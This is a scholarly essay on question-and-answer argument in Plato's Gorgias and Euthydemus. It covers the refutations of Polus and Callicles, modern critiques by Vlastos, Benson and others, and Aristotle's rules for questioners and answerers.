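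The one-witness rule protects a lone dissenter, because no majority counts against him until he is convinced himself. It also makes the questioner's task harder, because he must convince the person who most wants to resist him. But one man's assent is weak evidence that a claim is true. An answerer may agree to something false because he can't think of an objection, and the rule excludes the views of listeners who might have thought of one. Socrates also relies on the majority to some extent in the argument that follows, when he reminds Polus that most of mankind agrees with one of the premises (475d).

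### Whether doing wrong is worse than suffering it

Socrates says that Polus and everyone else already believe that doing wrong is worse than suffering it. Polus replies that nobody does, and Socrates sets out to show that Polus himself believes it (474b–475e). Lamb translates the key word, *aischron*, as "foul", but most scholars prefer "shameful".

1. Polus holds that suffering wrong is worse than doing it. He grants, however, that doing wrong is more shameful.
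2. Fine things, such as bodies, colours, sounds, laws and studies, are fine because they are beneficial or pleasant or both.
3. Shameful things are shameful for the opposite reasons, so the more shameful of two things must be more painful or worse or both.
4. People who do wrong are not in more pain than people who suffer it.
5. So doing wrong is not more shameful because it is more painful, and it must be because it is worse.

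Polus likes the second step and compliments Socrates on it, but he answers later questions less cheerfully. When Socrates asks whether he would choose the worse and more shameful thing, he hesitates, and Socrates tells him to submit to the argument as he would to a doctor. Polus, who is Socrates' main witness, then answers rather guardedly that he would not choose it, and that nobody else would either, "by this argument at least".

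The American scholar Gregory Vlastos argued in 1967 that Polus need not have given in. The blog post *Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?* (2005) sets out his objection that "painful" means nothing definite until one says to whom. Socrates had explained that a fine body gives pleasure to the people who look at it, so a shameful act should be one that pains the people who see it or think about it. But in step 4 he asks about the pain of the wrongdoer and the victim. To keep to his own account, he would have had to ask whether doing wrong or suffering it is more painful to contemplate. Vlastos thinks this question has no clear answer. Polus could have said that most people feel resentment more easily than pity, so the sight of a villain doing well hurts them more than the sight of an innocent man suffering. Doing wrong would then be more painful to contemplate, and therefore more shameful,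 without having to be worse.

If Socrates meant the pain of the two parties throughout, step 4 would be safe but step 2 would lose its support, since a beautiful colour pleases whoever sees it and has no feelings of its own. "Worse" is ambiguous in the same way. Socrates needs doing wrong to be worse for the person who does it, because if it is worse only for the victim or the city, Polus can accept the conclusion and still prefer to be Archelaus.

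The answerer in the *Dissoi Logoi* left out this qualification, and Protagoras supplied it in his speech about oil and dung. Polus had little help in noticing it, because Socrates mentions the onlookers only once, in his question about bodies, ten questions before he asks about the wrongdoer's pain.

Vlastos called Socrates' victory over Polus hollow and thought Plato had missed the fault. According to the blog post, there is a good reply. Roberts, in *Callicles' Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato's Gorgias*, reports that other scholars have defended the argument as valid once its ambiguities are removed, even if it has other problems. They may be right, but Polus never heard that version. He said yes to ambiguous questions, and Socrates accepted those answers.

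### Callicles blames shame

Polus had complained that shame drove Gorgias to claim that he could teach justice. Callicles thinks that Polus then made the same mistake (482c–483a). In his view, Polus was ashamed to say what he really thought, so he granted that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, and Socrates used that concession to refute him.

Callicles also accuses Socrates of tricking answerers by asking his next question about what is shameful by nature when they mean what is shameful by convention, and vice versa. Callicles says that doing wrong is more shameful by convention, but that suffering wrong is more shameful by nature because it is worse. Roberts points out that the conclusion would not follow if Polus's admission in step 1 concerned what is shameful by convention and the principle in step 3 concerned what is shameful by nature. But Roberts doubts that Polus had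 this distinction in mind, since nothing Polus says suggests it.

The evidence that shame led to the concession is better for Gorgias than for Polus. Gorgias has just said that it would be shameful to stop, and he is answering in front of possible pupils. When Socrates asks Polus whether doing wrong or suffering it is more shameful, Polus says "Doing it" with no sign of reluctance. Callicles, who attributes both men's concessions to shame, may be assuming that everybody secretly thinks as he does.

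If Callicles is right that Gorgias or Polus conceded from shame, that man broke the sincerity rule by agreeing with Socrates on something he did not believe. The crowd that Socrates claims to dismiss would also have influenced the result, since the answerer was worrying about what it would think. But a person may be ashamed to call an injustice admirable because he does not find it admirable. Socrates later tells Callicles that what Polus supposedly conceded from shame was true (508b–c), but that does not settle whether Polus believed it.

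In both cases a bystander objected to the damaging admission. Polus saw what had gone wrong for Gorgias, and Callicles offered an explanation of what had gone wrong for Polus. A listener can think back over the steps while the answerer is busy with the next question, which is a reason to let bystanders speak even if they do not vote. But spotting Gorgias's mistake did not make Polus a better answerer when his own turn came, and Callicles soon stopped cooperating altogether.

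### What a refutation proves

Even if Polus had been sincere and every question had been clear, the argument would have left him free to choose which belief to give up. He could do as Socrates wants and stop saying that suffering wrong is worse than doing it. He could also deny that doing wrong is more shameful, as Callicles would, reject the account of what makes things fine, or change his mind about who feels more pain.

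Socrates left the matter open with Gorgias, saying that it would take a long discussion to find out where the truth lay (461a–b). With Polus he claims more firmly that he spoke the truth, because doing wrong "really is more evil" (475e). Vlastos later used the phrase "the problem of the elenchus" for the question of how Socrates can claim this much when he has given no reason for his premises. According to the survey *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), most of the scholarship on Socratic refutation over a quarter of a century went into solving this problem, dissolving it or criticising other people's attempts.

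Vlastos proposed a solution of his own in 1983. Potter (1993), in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, gives the two assumptions that Vlastos attributed to Socrates:

- **A.** Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- **B.** Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.

Suppose Socrates held a false moral belief. By A, he would also hold true beliefs that entail its negation, so his beliefs would be inconsistent, which B rules out. It follows that all his moral beliefs are true, including the belief that doing wrong is worse than suffering it. Assumption A would also explain why Socrates can let Polus retract anything. If Polus takes back one premise to save a false claim, he will still have other true beliefs that Socrates can use against that claim.

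Potter objects that people can lose true beliefs. Suppose a man has a false belief and only one true belief that conflicts with it. If he gives up the true one, his beliefs become consistent, but one of them is still false. To rule this out, Vlastos's Socrates would have to assume that everyone has some true beliefs they can never give up. Socrates' evidence for assumption B is that his beliefs have survived many arguments, so he cannot have had that evidence when he began. Potter also points out that a false belief can survive many arguments if they are weak, which is a particular worry when one party argues much better than the other. Socrates could have built up the same record with false but consistent beliefs, as long as he kept meeting people like Polus.

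Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, thinks Vlastos was solving the wrong problem. Socrates requires only that the answerer believe the premises and recognise that he believes them. But the answerer also believes the claim under attack, so Socrates has no reason to trust the premises more. Benson concludes that a refutation tests whether the answerer has the wisdom he claims, which he lacks if his beliefs conflict.

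On this reading, the refutation of Gorgias helps a prospective pupil decide whether to pay his fee, by showing that Gorgias cannot give a consistent account of what he teaches. The reading is harder to reconcile with what Socrates says to Polus, because there he plainly claims to have shown that something is true. Benson does explain how Socrates can tell Polus that he already believes what he denies. On his account, Socrates counts everything that follows from the beliefs a man recognises as something the man believes. In that broad sense, Polus believes both that suffering wrong is worse than doing it and that doing wrong is worse than suffering it.

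Socrates fails to persuade most of the people he questions even of their own ignorance. Benson counts 21 people in the shorter dialogues whose claims to wisdom Socrates examines. None turns out to be wise, but only seven come to accept that they are ignorant, and neither Gorgias nor Polus is among them.

The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, agrees that the method leads at best to consistency. He adds that if some of our beliefs are false and we don't know which, we may throw out true ones to make the rest agree. Davidson still admired Vlastos's paper and thought that Plato returned late in life to the hope of reaching truth through consistency.

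Socrates sounds both certain and uncertain about his conclusion. Late in the dialogue he tells Callicles that arguments of "iron and adamant" hold it in place, but adds that this is only how it seems (508e–509a). He says he does not know how the matter stands, only that nobody he has met has been able to deny it without becoming ridiculous. He invites Callicles, or someone bolder, to undo the argument.

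Roberts finds no new argument in the pages leading up to this claim that doing wrong is worse. Socrates spends those pages attacking Callicles' view that the best life is one of unlimited appetite. Roberts thinks this attack is Socrates' indirect reply to Callicles' objection to the argument against Polus, because the objection depended on that view. Even if the reply succeeds, it only removes the objection. Nobody in the dialogue asks for whom doing wrong is supposed to be painful.

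## The Gorgias: Callicles stops agreeing

Callicles blames shame for the defeats of Gorgias and Polus and claims to speak frankly himself. He opens with an uninterrupted speech of about four pages (482c–486d). He says the weak majority made the laws to frighten the strong, but nature shows among both animals and cities that the stronger should have more. He then tells Socrates that philosophy suits a boy, but a grown man who still practises it deserves a whipping. If someone hauled Socrates into court on a false charge, Callicles says, he would stand there dizzy and gaping, and would be executed if the accuser asked for the death penalty. Plato wrote this after an Athenian jury had condemned Socrates in 399 BCE.

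Socrates does not object to the length of Callicles' speech. He compares Callicles to a touchstone, a stone used to test gold, and says that Callicles has the knowledge, goodwill and frankness needed to test a soul. Socrates concludes that whatever they agree on will be true and need no further test (486d–487e). He had treated Polus's assent as the only evidence that counted, but he now treats assent from a good enough answerer as proof.

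Socrates has thin grounds for thinking Callicles good enough. He says that many Athenians would vouch for Callicles' education, though he has just told Polus that a crowd of witnesses proves nothing. He also once overheard Callicles and some friends warning one another against too much philosophy. Irani thinks that Socrates' praise is sincere because Callicles gives reasons in his speech for his view of how to live, though the praise is easy to read as ironic.

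### Frank answers

Socrates asks whether "better", "superior" and "stronger" mean the same thing, and at first Callicles answers plainly that they do. Socrates replies that the many are stronger than the one man they restrain, so their rules are those of the superior and the better, and are therefore fair by nature. But the many believe in equal shares and think doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. Callicles asks whether Socrates isn't ashamed, at his age, to catch at words and treat a slip of the tongue as a stroke of luck (489b–c). He says he never meant that a pack of muscular slaves could lay down the law.

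The charge is half fair. Socrates admits he had guessed all along that Callicles meant something else, so he drew his conclusion from a meaning he did not think Callicles intended. But he had first asked the right question, and Callicles had given the wrong answer. In his speech Callicles had slid between "better" and "stronger" without explanation, which a listener could easily have missed. Under questioning he changes his account of who the better are, first to the wiser and then to men who are wise and manly in public affairs. In between, Socrates asks whether the best shoemaker should walk about in the biggest shoes, and Callicles complains that he never stops talking about cobblers and cooks. By 491d Callicles' claim is much clearer than it was in the speech.

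Callicles can also refuse a step. He says that a happy man lets his desires grow as large as possible and satisfies them all. Socrates compares such a man to someone who must pour day and night into leaky jars, and an orderly man to someone who fills sound jars and can rest. He asks twice whether this changes Callicles' mind, and Callicles says no both times (493d, 494a). Callicles answers that a man with full jars has no pleasure left and lives like a stone.

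### Answers to please Gorgias

Socrates asks whether a man with an itch would be happy if he could scratch it all his life, and Callicles says yes. Socrates then raises a sexual example that both men find disgraceful, and asks whether there are pleasures that are not good. Callicles replies that pleasant and good are the same, "so that my statement may not be inconsistent" (495a).

Callicles is now defending a position whether or not he believes it. Socrates protests that a man who speaks against his own convictions is no longer fit to look for the truth with him. Callicles retorts that Socrates does the same. Socrates asks whether Callicles really holds the view, Callicles says he does, and they go on. Socrates can enforce the sincerity rule only by asking again, and someone who answered insincerely the first time can do so again.

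Socrates then argues that pleasure is not the good. The same eyes can't be healthy and diseased at once, or lose health and disease together, and he says the same is true of good and bad generally. But a thirsty man who drinks feels pain and pleasure at once, and both stop together. Callicles says that he can't follow such subtleties and complains about petty questions. Gorgias keeps the conversation going by asking him to answer for the company's sake. He tells Callicles that his answers don't matter, because his own credit is not at stake, and that he should let Socrates refute him however he likes (497b). Callicles then tells Socrates to carry on with his "little cramped questions", since Gorgias wishes it.

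In a second argument, Callicles grants that good things make people good and that cowards enjoy an enemy's retreat at least as much as brave men do. If pleasure is the good, cowards must then be at least as good as the brave. Callicles then says that he has been watching Socrates take a childish delight in every concession, even one made "in jest", and that of course some pleasures are better than others (499b). His answers don't show whether he was joking or had lost and wanted the loss not to count. Socrates replies that he must make the best of what he gets.

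Socrates begs Callicles, in the name of friendship, to stop joking and giving random answers (500b). Callicles soon says he is agreeing so that the argument can finish, and to gratify Gorgias (501c). Even so, he can still see what a question leaves out when he cares about the subject. When Socrates asks whether orators aim at the citizens' good or only at pleasing them, Callicles says the question is not so simple, because some do care about the citizens (503a). Socrates accepts the distinction and asks for names, and Callicles offers Themistocles, Cimon, Miltiades and Pericles.

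A rule of short answers works only if the answerer says what he believes, can refuse a step, and wants to go on. Callicles could refuse a step, but he lost the will to go on. Gorgias could press him to keep answering, but answers given under pressure are weaker evidence of what the answerer thinks. Socrates' own pleas weakened the evidence in the same way.

### Socrates answers himself

When Socrates concludes that restraint is better for the soul than licence, Callicles says that he has no idea what Socrates means and doesn't care, and that he answered only to oblige Gorgias (505c). He suggests that Socrates finish alone. Socrates agrees, on condition that anyone present who hears him admit something false must seize on it and refute him. He says that he does not speak as someone who knows (506a). He then asks and answers his own questions (506c–507c):

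1. Each thing is good through its own virtue, which consists in a certain order.
2. An orderly soul is therefore good, and an orderly soul is a temperate one.
3. A temperate man does what is fitting towards gods and men, and pursues and avoids what he should, so he is also pious, just and brave.
4. Such a man is completely good, a good man does well, and whoever does well is happy.

The fourth step needed an objection because "doing well", in Greek as in English, can mean either acting well or getting on well in life. Callicles' case is that a just man can act well and still end up robbed, beaten or dead, so he had good reason to ask which meaning Socrates intended. But when Socrates had paused earlier to invite corrections, Callicles said only, "Proceed, good sir", and nobody else spoke up. Socrates kept his questions short, but because he was also answering them himself, he was giving a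 long speech.

Callicles does answer again, sometimes with real approval (510b), but mostly to get the discussion over with. When Socrates asks whether a herdsman who makes tame animals wild is a bad one, Callicles says yes, "to oblige you" (516b). He then does not dispute that Pericles left the Athenians wilder than he found them. Socrates concludes that Pericles was not a good statesman. Callicles says that this is only Socrates' opinion, and Socrates replies that, by what Callicles has admitted, it is Callicles' opinion too. At one point Socrates asks whether they have agreed on something, gets no answer, and answers for Callicles that they have (515c). Callicles' insincere agreement did not change his beliefs, but Socrates still used it as a premise. Before a jury that judged by the admissions, Callicles could have lost his case.

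### Conviction and teaching

Socrates breaks his own rule about length so often that Callicles eventually taunts him with it. Irani discusses four long speeches:

- an account of rhetoric as a kind of cookery for the soul (464b–465d)
- the story of the jars, in two versions (492e–494a)
- an attack on Pericles and other statesmen for filling the city with harbours and walls without regard for justice (517b–519d)
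- a closing myth in which judges examine the naked souls of the dead (523a–527c), which takes more than four pages

Socrates excuses the first long speech by telling Polus that he had not understood the short answers (465e–466a). He blames the third speech on Callicles' refusal to answer. Callicles asks whether Socrates could not speak unless somebody answered him, and Socrates says that apparently he can (519d–e).

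Irani thinks these speeches are consistent with Socrates' concern for the distinction he draws early on with Gorgias, between persuasion that produces knowledge and persuasion that produces only belief (453d–455a). A teacher of arithmetic and an orator in court both persuade, but only the teacher gives his listeners knowledge. Socrates doesn't tie teaching to short questions in that passage. Irani argues that each speech helps someone understand a position, and that the story of the jars did so faster than the questioning before it, because it led Callicles to say outright that living pleasantly means having as much as possible flow in.

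On this view, Socrates also had a good reason not to answer Callicles' long speech with one of his own. The listeners would have chosen whichever speech they liked better, and nobody would have examined Callicles' assumptions. Socrates gave Glaucon a similar reason in the *Republic*, when he said that an exchange of speeches would need judges.

But Irani must mean something weaker by "teaching" than Socrates did. Socrates told Gorgias that teaching produces knowledge, and that knowledge, unlike belief, is never false. He now denies having knowledge about how to live. He may still help Callicles understand a view, but someone can understand a view and reject it, as Callicles did with the image of the jars.

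The distinction is also hard for a listener to use. Gorgias and Socrates agree that people who have learnt something and people who merely believe it have both been persuaded, so a listener can't tell from feeling persuaded whether he has learnt anything. He can easily tell that a speech is long, but he might have to answer or ask questions about it to find out whether it has taught him anything. So even if Irani is right about what Socrates wants, short answers are still a useful test.

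*What Is True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias?* (Dow 2024) gives more weight to the setting. According to Dow, Socrates rejects speaking to courts and assemblies altogether, even for an orator with the best intentions, because a crowd lacks knowledge and there is no time to teach it. Dow takes Socrates' claim to be one of the few Athenians who practise true politics (521d) to refer to small-scale conversation. His main evidence is that Socrates always presents a choice between two lives, the orator's and the philosopher's, and never offers the life of an honest orator as a third. Callicles brought up orators who care for the citizens, and Socrates took up the idea to show that Athens had never had one. Dow concedes that this history does not prove such an orator impossible.

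Dow's reading allows long speeches in private, so Irani could still be right about what Socrates does in front of Callicles. They disagree more about speeches to a crowd. If only the speaker's aim mattered, a well-meaning orator could teach the Assembly, but on Dow's view he could not.

### Whether the method failed

Irani's list does not include one of Socrates' longest speeches, a two-page argument that saving lives is no great thing (511c–513c). Socrates says that a ship's pilot charges two drachmas at most to bring a whole family safely from Egypt, and doesn't boast about it because he can't tell which passengers he Benefited by not letting them drown. Callicles replies that Socrates seems right, though he can't tell how, but that he feels as most people do and doesn't quite believe him (513c). Callicles comes closest to yielding here, after an uninterrupted speech.

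Kaiser (2017), in *Argumentativ überwunden, aber nicht überzeugt?*, reports that scholars frequently read the dialogue as the story of Socrates' failure to convince Callicles, who grows more indignant as the refutations accumulate. Cayer (2026), in *Plato’s Criticism of Socrates*, thinks Plato meant to show that Socrates' spoken questioning is ineffective. On this account, Callicles is wrong to recommend a tyrannical life of rhetoric, but right that Socrates has too little experience of human affairs to make anyone just. Cayer concludes that Plato's written dialogues are safer, but does not conclude that they work better.

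Lewis takes an opposing view in *Refutative Rhetoric As True Rhetoric in The Gorgias*. He thinks Socrates is manipulating all three of his opponents to persuade the young men who came to hear Gorgias, and is not trying to persuade Callicles. Silencing his opponents may be enough for that purpose, which would explain why Socrates carries on after Callicles gives up. But this reading fits badly with Socrates' claim to Polus that he achieves nothing unless the man in front of him agrees. If Lewis is right, the short-answer exchange was itself a display, and the people it was meant to persuade took no part in it. They did have some warning, because Callicles said aloud that he was agreeing only to please Gorgias.

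If Socrates' aim was to change Callicles' mind by getting his sincere agreement, he failed. Whether the failure harmed Callicles depends on who was right about justice. But people are not foolish to doubt an argument they can't answer when the person making it argues much better than they do. One step in Socrates' solo argument deserved an objection, and nobody raised one. The exchange let Callicles say that something seemed right and still withhold belief, and no vote followed to override him.

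That freedom would let him resist a good argument just as easily. Callicles doesn't say he suspects a mistake or ask to go back over the steps. Socrates thinks love of the Athenian people is holding him back, which may be true, since Callicles' career depends on pleasing them. Socrates predicts that Callicles will be persuaded if they examine the same questions more than once, and better (513c–d). Going over the steps again might show Callicles why the conclusion is true, or where the argument goes wrong. It might also wear him down, as Gorgias' requests had already done.

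## The Euthydemus: short answers used as a trap, and Aristotle's rules against it

In the *Protagoras* and the *Gorgias*, Socrates demands short answers and the sophists put up with it. In Plato's *Euthydemus* (tr. Lamb, 1924), the sophists ask the questions, and Socrates keeps trying to say more.

Euthydemus and Dionysodorus are elderly brothers from Chios who used to teach fighting in armour and speaking in court. According to Socrates, they took up disputation only a year or two ago and can now refute any statement, true or false. They claim to teach virtue faster and better than anyone else. Socrates meets them at the Lyceum, a public gymnasium, and asks them to prove it by persuading Cleinias, a boy from Alcibiades' family, to care about wisdom and virtue. Euthydemus agrees, provided the boy will answer questions. Benjamin Jowett, in the introduction to his translation of the Euthydemus,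 admits it looks like an elaborate jest but thinks it has a fair claim to be the oldest treatise on logic.

### Whether the wise or the ignorant learn

Euthydemus asks Cleinias which people learn, the wise or the ignorant (275d–277c). Lamb's word is "foolish", but the Greek, *amatheis*, covers both. The boy blushes and looks to Socrates for help. Dionysodorus leans over and whispers to Socrates, smiling, that they will refute the lad whichever way he answers. Cleinias says that the wise learn, and Euthydemus gets him to grant the following:

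1. While Cleinias was learning things at school, he did not yet know them.
2. He was not wise when he did not know those things, so he was ignorant.
3. So the ignorant learn, and not the wise.

The brothers' followers cheer. Before Cleinias can get his breath back, Dionysodorus asks which pupils learnt what the writing-master dictated. The boy says the wise ones did, which reverses the previous conclusion.

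Euthydemus then asks whether learners learn what they know or what they don't know. Cleinias says what they don't know. Euthydemus gets him to agree that he knows all his letters, that the master dictates nothing but letters, and that he learns what the master dictates, so he must learn what he knows. Dionysodorus then tells the boy that Euthydemus is deceiving him, and argues the opposite: to learn is to receive knowledge, and people receive only what they do not already have. Euthydemus is about to try for a third fall, like a wrestler, when Socrates steps in.

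Socrates explains that the Greek verb for "learn" has two uses. It can mean acquiring knowledge one lacked, or using knowledge one already has to follow what somebody says or does, though people more often call the second "understanding". The ignorant learn in the first sense and the knowledgeable in the second. "Wise" also changes meaning, though Socrates does not mention it. In step 2 the wise are those who already know the lesson, but in the question about dictation they are the bright boys.

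Cleinias could have stopped the first refutation by answering "Not about those" when Euthydemus asked whether he was wise when he did not know those things, since a clever boy can be ignorant of a lesson he has not had yet. Against the argument about letters, he needed to say that he knew all the letters "but not the piece", because he did not know the order in which the master would dictate them.

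The brothers also gave Cleinias a clue by proving both answers, since at least one of the proofs must be bad if the two answers really exclude each other. But he had no time to think about this. Socrates compares the brothers to people who pull a stool away from someone about to sit down, and says a person could learn all such tricks and be no wiser about how things are.

Socrates then shows the brothers how he would like them to talk to Cleinias, and he too uses short questions. Some of his steps are no better than theirs. He asks whether any pilots have better luck at sea, "as a general rule", than the wise ones, and Cleinias says no. Soon they agree that a man who has wisdom does not also need good luck. They have dropped "as a general rule", although a skilled pilot can still meet a storm. But Socrates has told Cleinias how the brothers tricked him, and he asks him to check that the two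 of them have left nothing off their list of good things. Later Cleinias rejects two of Socrates' suggestions, and his reasons are so good that Crito, the friend to whom Socrates tells the story, does not believe they came from the boy.

### A proof that Socrates knows everything

When Socrates and Cleinias fail to find the knowledge that makes people happy, Euthydemus offers to prove that Socrates already has it (293b–296d). He argues that Socrates knows something, so he is "knowing". Socrates answers, "Certainly, in just that something," but Euthydemus says this makes no difference. He argues that Socrates would also be "not knowing" if there were anything he did not know, and nobody can both be and not be the same thing, so if Socrates knows one thing he knows everything. Socrates' qualification blocks this argument, because a person can know one thing and not know another.

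The brothers accept that they too must know everything, including carpentry, cobbling and the number of the stars. Ctesippus, a young admirer of Cleinias, asks each of them how many teeth the other has. He says he will believe them about everything else if a count proves them right. They think he is making fun of them and refuse. Ctesippus has found a consequence of the argument that anyone could check by counting, though he has not said what is wrong with the argument itself.

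Euthydemus now offers to make Socrates admit that he knows everything, and this time he polices the answers. Socrates asks what he should do when he does not understand a question. Euthydemus tells him to answer whatever meaning he takes from it, and says he will be content even if the two of them have different meanings in mind. Socrates refuses, Euthydemus calls him an old dotard, and Socrates gives in, saying that he does not want to lose his chance of lessons. The argument then goes like this:

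1. Socrates knows what he knows by some means. He first says "by means of my soul", and Euthydemus complains that he is answering more than the question.
2. He always knows by this means. He first says "always, whenever I know", and Euthydemus tells him to stop adding qualifications.
3. He knows everything by this means. He adds "that is, that I know", and Euthydemus complains again.
4. So Socrates always knows, and knows everything. He knew it all at birth, and before heaven and earth existed.

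Socrates' mention of the soul makes no difference to the argument, but his other two additions would each block part of the conclusion. "Whenever I know, I know by this means" is true even of a man who has known one thing for one hour. If Socrates drops "whenever I know", he seems to say that he always has knowledge. Similarly, "I know by this means everything that I know" is true however little the speaker knows.

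Socrates offers to withdraw his last qualification, "that I know", but Euthydemus says he wants no concessions. He asks instead whether Socrates could know all things if he did not know everything. Socrates says that would be most surprising, and Euthydemus announces that Socrates has admitted to knowing all things. But Socrates has granted only that *if* he knows all things, he knows everything, which is true of anybody, and his qualification still stood when Euthydemus drew the conclusion.

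The brothers demand short answers without any of the reasons Socrates gives for them elsewhere. Socrates told Gorgias that he would ask even about obvious points so that neither of them had to guess at the other's meaning, whereas Euthydemus orders his answerer to guess. The brothers also control who asks. When Socrates asks Dionysodorus a question, Dionysodorus tells him to answer first because, he says, Socrates has admitted that Dionysodorus is wise (287c–d).

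In Plato's *Sophist* (tr. Fowler, 1921), a visitor from Elea makes short argument part of the definition of a sophist (268b). He describes two sorts of people who pretend to know what they suspect they do not. The popular orator, or demagogue, makes long speeches to a crowd. The sophist uses short speeches in private and "forces the person who converses with him to contradict himself". But Socrates also uses short questions to make people contradict themselves. He says that he is ignorant too, so on this definition only the pretence of knowledge separates a sophist from him, and an answerer can't easily detect that pretence from the questions.

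### The rules of the game

Plato's pupil Aristotle (384–322 BCE) wrote the first known manual for these contests. Book 8 of the *Topics* explains how to ask and answer questions, and *On Sophistical Refutations*, the sequel to the *Topics*, deals with tricks. Aristotle says he found no earlier work on the subject to build on. Paid teachers had pupils memorize ready-made arguments, which he compares to claiming to teach shoemaking but giving the pupil several pairs of shoes. Similarly, by the end of Plato's *Euthydemus*, Ctesippus has picked up the brothers' tricks by watching and is using them himself.

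In the game Aristotle describes, the answerer defends a thesis, and the questioner tries to make him accept the wildest paradoxes that follow from it. The answerer tries to show that the thesis is to blame for these, not his handling of it. Aristotle says a question must allow a yes or no answer, so "Good means this, or this, does it not?" qualifies but "What is man?" does not.

An answerer in this game can defend a thesis he does not hold, which Socrates' sincerity rule forbids. Aristotle lists requiring a man to say only what he thinks as one way to draw him into a paradox or a fallacy. People profess noble opinions but want what benefits them, so a questioner can attack whichever of the two they state. One of Aristotle's examples of a question with no comfortable answer is whether it is preferable to suffer injustice or to do it, which is close to what Socrates asked Polus.

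Aristotle also defines a refutation more strictly than Plato's speakers do. It must follow necessarily from what the answerer granted, without assuming the point at issue. It must also contradict what he asserted, not just the word he used, and do so in the same respect, relation, manner and time. Two is double of one and not double of three, so a questioner who concludes that two is both double and not double has ignored the relation. Aristotle counts thirteen ways of making a refutation look real when it is not, six that depend on language and seven that do not, including the converse error that Protagoras caught.

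Both of Euthydemus' traps are on Aristotle's list of fallacies. Aristotle uses a version of the trap about learners as his first example of ambiguity. The other trap, the proof that Socrates knows everything, treats "knowing" in some respect as "knowing" without qualification. Aristotle's example of that fallacy is a man who swears that he will break an oath and then breaks it. Keeping this one oath does not make him a keeper of oaths in general. Aristotle also mentions an argument by Euthydemus about warships at Piraeus that does not come from Plato's dialogue, so Plato probably did not entirely invent Euthydemus' style of arguing.

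### The questioner's devices

In the *Topics*, Aristotle recommends several ways of getting an answerer to grant what he might otherwise refuse:

- Hide the conclusion. Do not ask for the premise you need, but for something more remote that implies it, and leave the intermediate conclusions unstated. When you finally announce the result, people should still be asking how it came about.
- Ask for the premises out of order, mixing those for one conclusion with those for another.
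- Seem impartial. Raise an objection against yourself now and then, say that a view is "generally held", and don't insist on a point even if you need it.
- Ask for the most important point last, because people tend to refuse the first things a questioner wants. With people who think themselves clever at answering, ask for it first, because they say yes readily and quibble only at the end.
- Pad the argument with things it does not need, so that nobody can find the fallacy among the details.

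*On Sophistical Refutations* lists length, speed and anger as further ways to trap an answerer. Answerers find it hard to keep many things in view at once, look ahead less when they fall behind, and take less care when they are upset. A questioner can anger an answerer by openly and shamelessly trying to cheat him. He can also pair a premise with its extreme opposite, asking whether a man should obey his parents in everything or disobey them in everything, or state his conclusion as if he had proved it. The brothers use speed on Cleinias, and Euthydemus' insults make Socrates give in, though apparently not from anger.

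Length is a surprising item on the list, because Socrates asked for short answers, saying he forgot long ones. But a hundred short answers make a long conversation, and only the questioner, who planned the order, knows which few answers he means to use.

Some of these tactics are fair. Aristotle says that questioners hide their conclusion only to win, but that anyone arguing against another person has to do it. Hiding it can also make answers more honest, because people who can't tell which answer the questioner wants are more willing to say what they think. An answerer who could see where Socrates was heading might deny something he believed in order to save his thesis. But if he can't see it, he also can't tell which answers need care.

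### The answerer's defences

The simplest defence is to say "I do not understand". Aristotle says that an answerer may always say this, and that nobody can force him to answer yes or no to a question with several meanings. If he sees the different meanings, he should say at once that the statement is true in one sense and false in another, because if he waits, nobody can tell whether he saw the difference at the start. If he misses the ambiguity and the questioner takes his yes in the wrong sense, he can still reply that he meant the other one.

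Aristotle says the answerer should also refuse a premise that is harder to accept than the conclusion the questioner wants to prove. An argument should use what people already accept to make a doubtful conclusion more credible. If a premise is plausible but irrelevant, the answerer can grant it and remark that it is the accepted view, which shows the listeners that he has noticed what kind of step it is.

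Aristotle also has a rule for general claims. Once the questioner has shown that something holds in several cases, he may demand that the answerer either accept the general claim or object to it, but he may not demand an objection before giving any cases. The answerer should grant the particular cases if they are true and then look for a counterexample. If he has none and still refuses the general claim, Aristotle calls him ill-tempered. Even an argument against the claim may not excuse him, since there are clever arguments for absurd conclusions, such as Zeno's argument that nothing can move. Aristotle adds that people should go on saying that things move, even though Zeno's argument is hard to solve. The same reasoning would give Callicles some support for not quite believing Socrates, even though he could not answer him.

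Over time, answerers learnt to use these defences. Aristotle reports that questioners used to insist on a plain yes or no, but that in his day they worded their questions so badly that answerers had to add corrections to their replies. Answerers had also started asking what a question had to do with the original subject, which made it harder to lead them astray.

### Cleinias answers again

If Euthydemus had to follow Aristotle's rules, Cleinias could respond to the question about learners by asking whether "learn" means acquiring knowledge or using it. If Euthydemus told him to answer according to whatever he took it to mean, Cleinias could say that the ignorant learn in the first sense and those who know learn in the second. Dionysodorus' whispered prediction that Cleinias would be refuted whichever way he answered would then fail. Euthydemus could still prove that Cleinias did not know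 his lessons before he learnt them, and Dionysodorus could still prove that boys who know their letters follow dictation, but neither proof would refute Cleinias because he would already have said both things.

If Cleinias misses the ambiguity and says, as he does in Plato, that the wise learn, he can still say that he was not wise "about those things". If he misses that chance too, he can wait for the conclusion and reply that by "the wise" he meant bright boys, and that nobody has shown that bright boys don't learn. Socrates let Polus take back an admission altogether, but Cleinias can only explain what he meant by his. A late explanation is also less convincing than an early distinction, because it may sound like an excuse to the onlookers.

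The argument about dictation relies on the claim that anyone who knows all the letters knows whatever a master dictates. Cleinias can answer with a counterexample, because he knows the alphabet but has never heard some poems.

### What the defences require

None of these replies is difficult to understand, and Socrates had called Cleinias a fairly fearless answerer because people were always coming to question him. The brothers still overturned his answers four times in a few minutes. Aristotle explains that it is easier to find the fault in an argument at leisure than to meet it quickly under questioning, and that even when an unpractised man sees the point, he often sees it too late. Aristotle explains the ambiguity of "learn" in a single sentence, but he was not being questioned at the time.

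Knowing the subject is not enough either. Aristotle says experts often lose to people who know nothing about their science, because the experts cannot draw distinctions and so say yes when they should not. Sometimes the audience thinks they said yes when they didn't. A doctor questioned by a practised sophist could be right about every medical fact and still seem to lose.

Aristotle says that some people see the ambiguity but keep quiet, because they face so many questions of this kind that they are afraid of seeming obstructive if they object to each one. He tells them not to hesitate, since they have a right to draw distinctions. But the right is useful only if the questioner or the audience respects it. Socrates knew which words he needed against Euthydemus, but he dropped "whenever I know" when Euthydemus scolded him. Plato probably means us to take this as a joke, but a real pupil who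 wanted the lessons might well have done the same. Nobody at the Lyceum told Euthydemus to accept the qualification, and the whole crowd applauded when the brothers finished.

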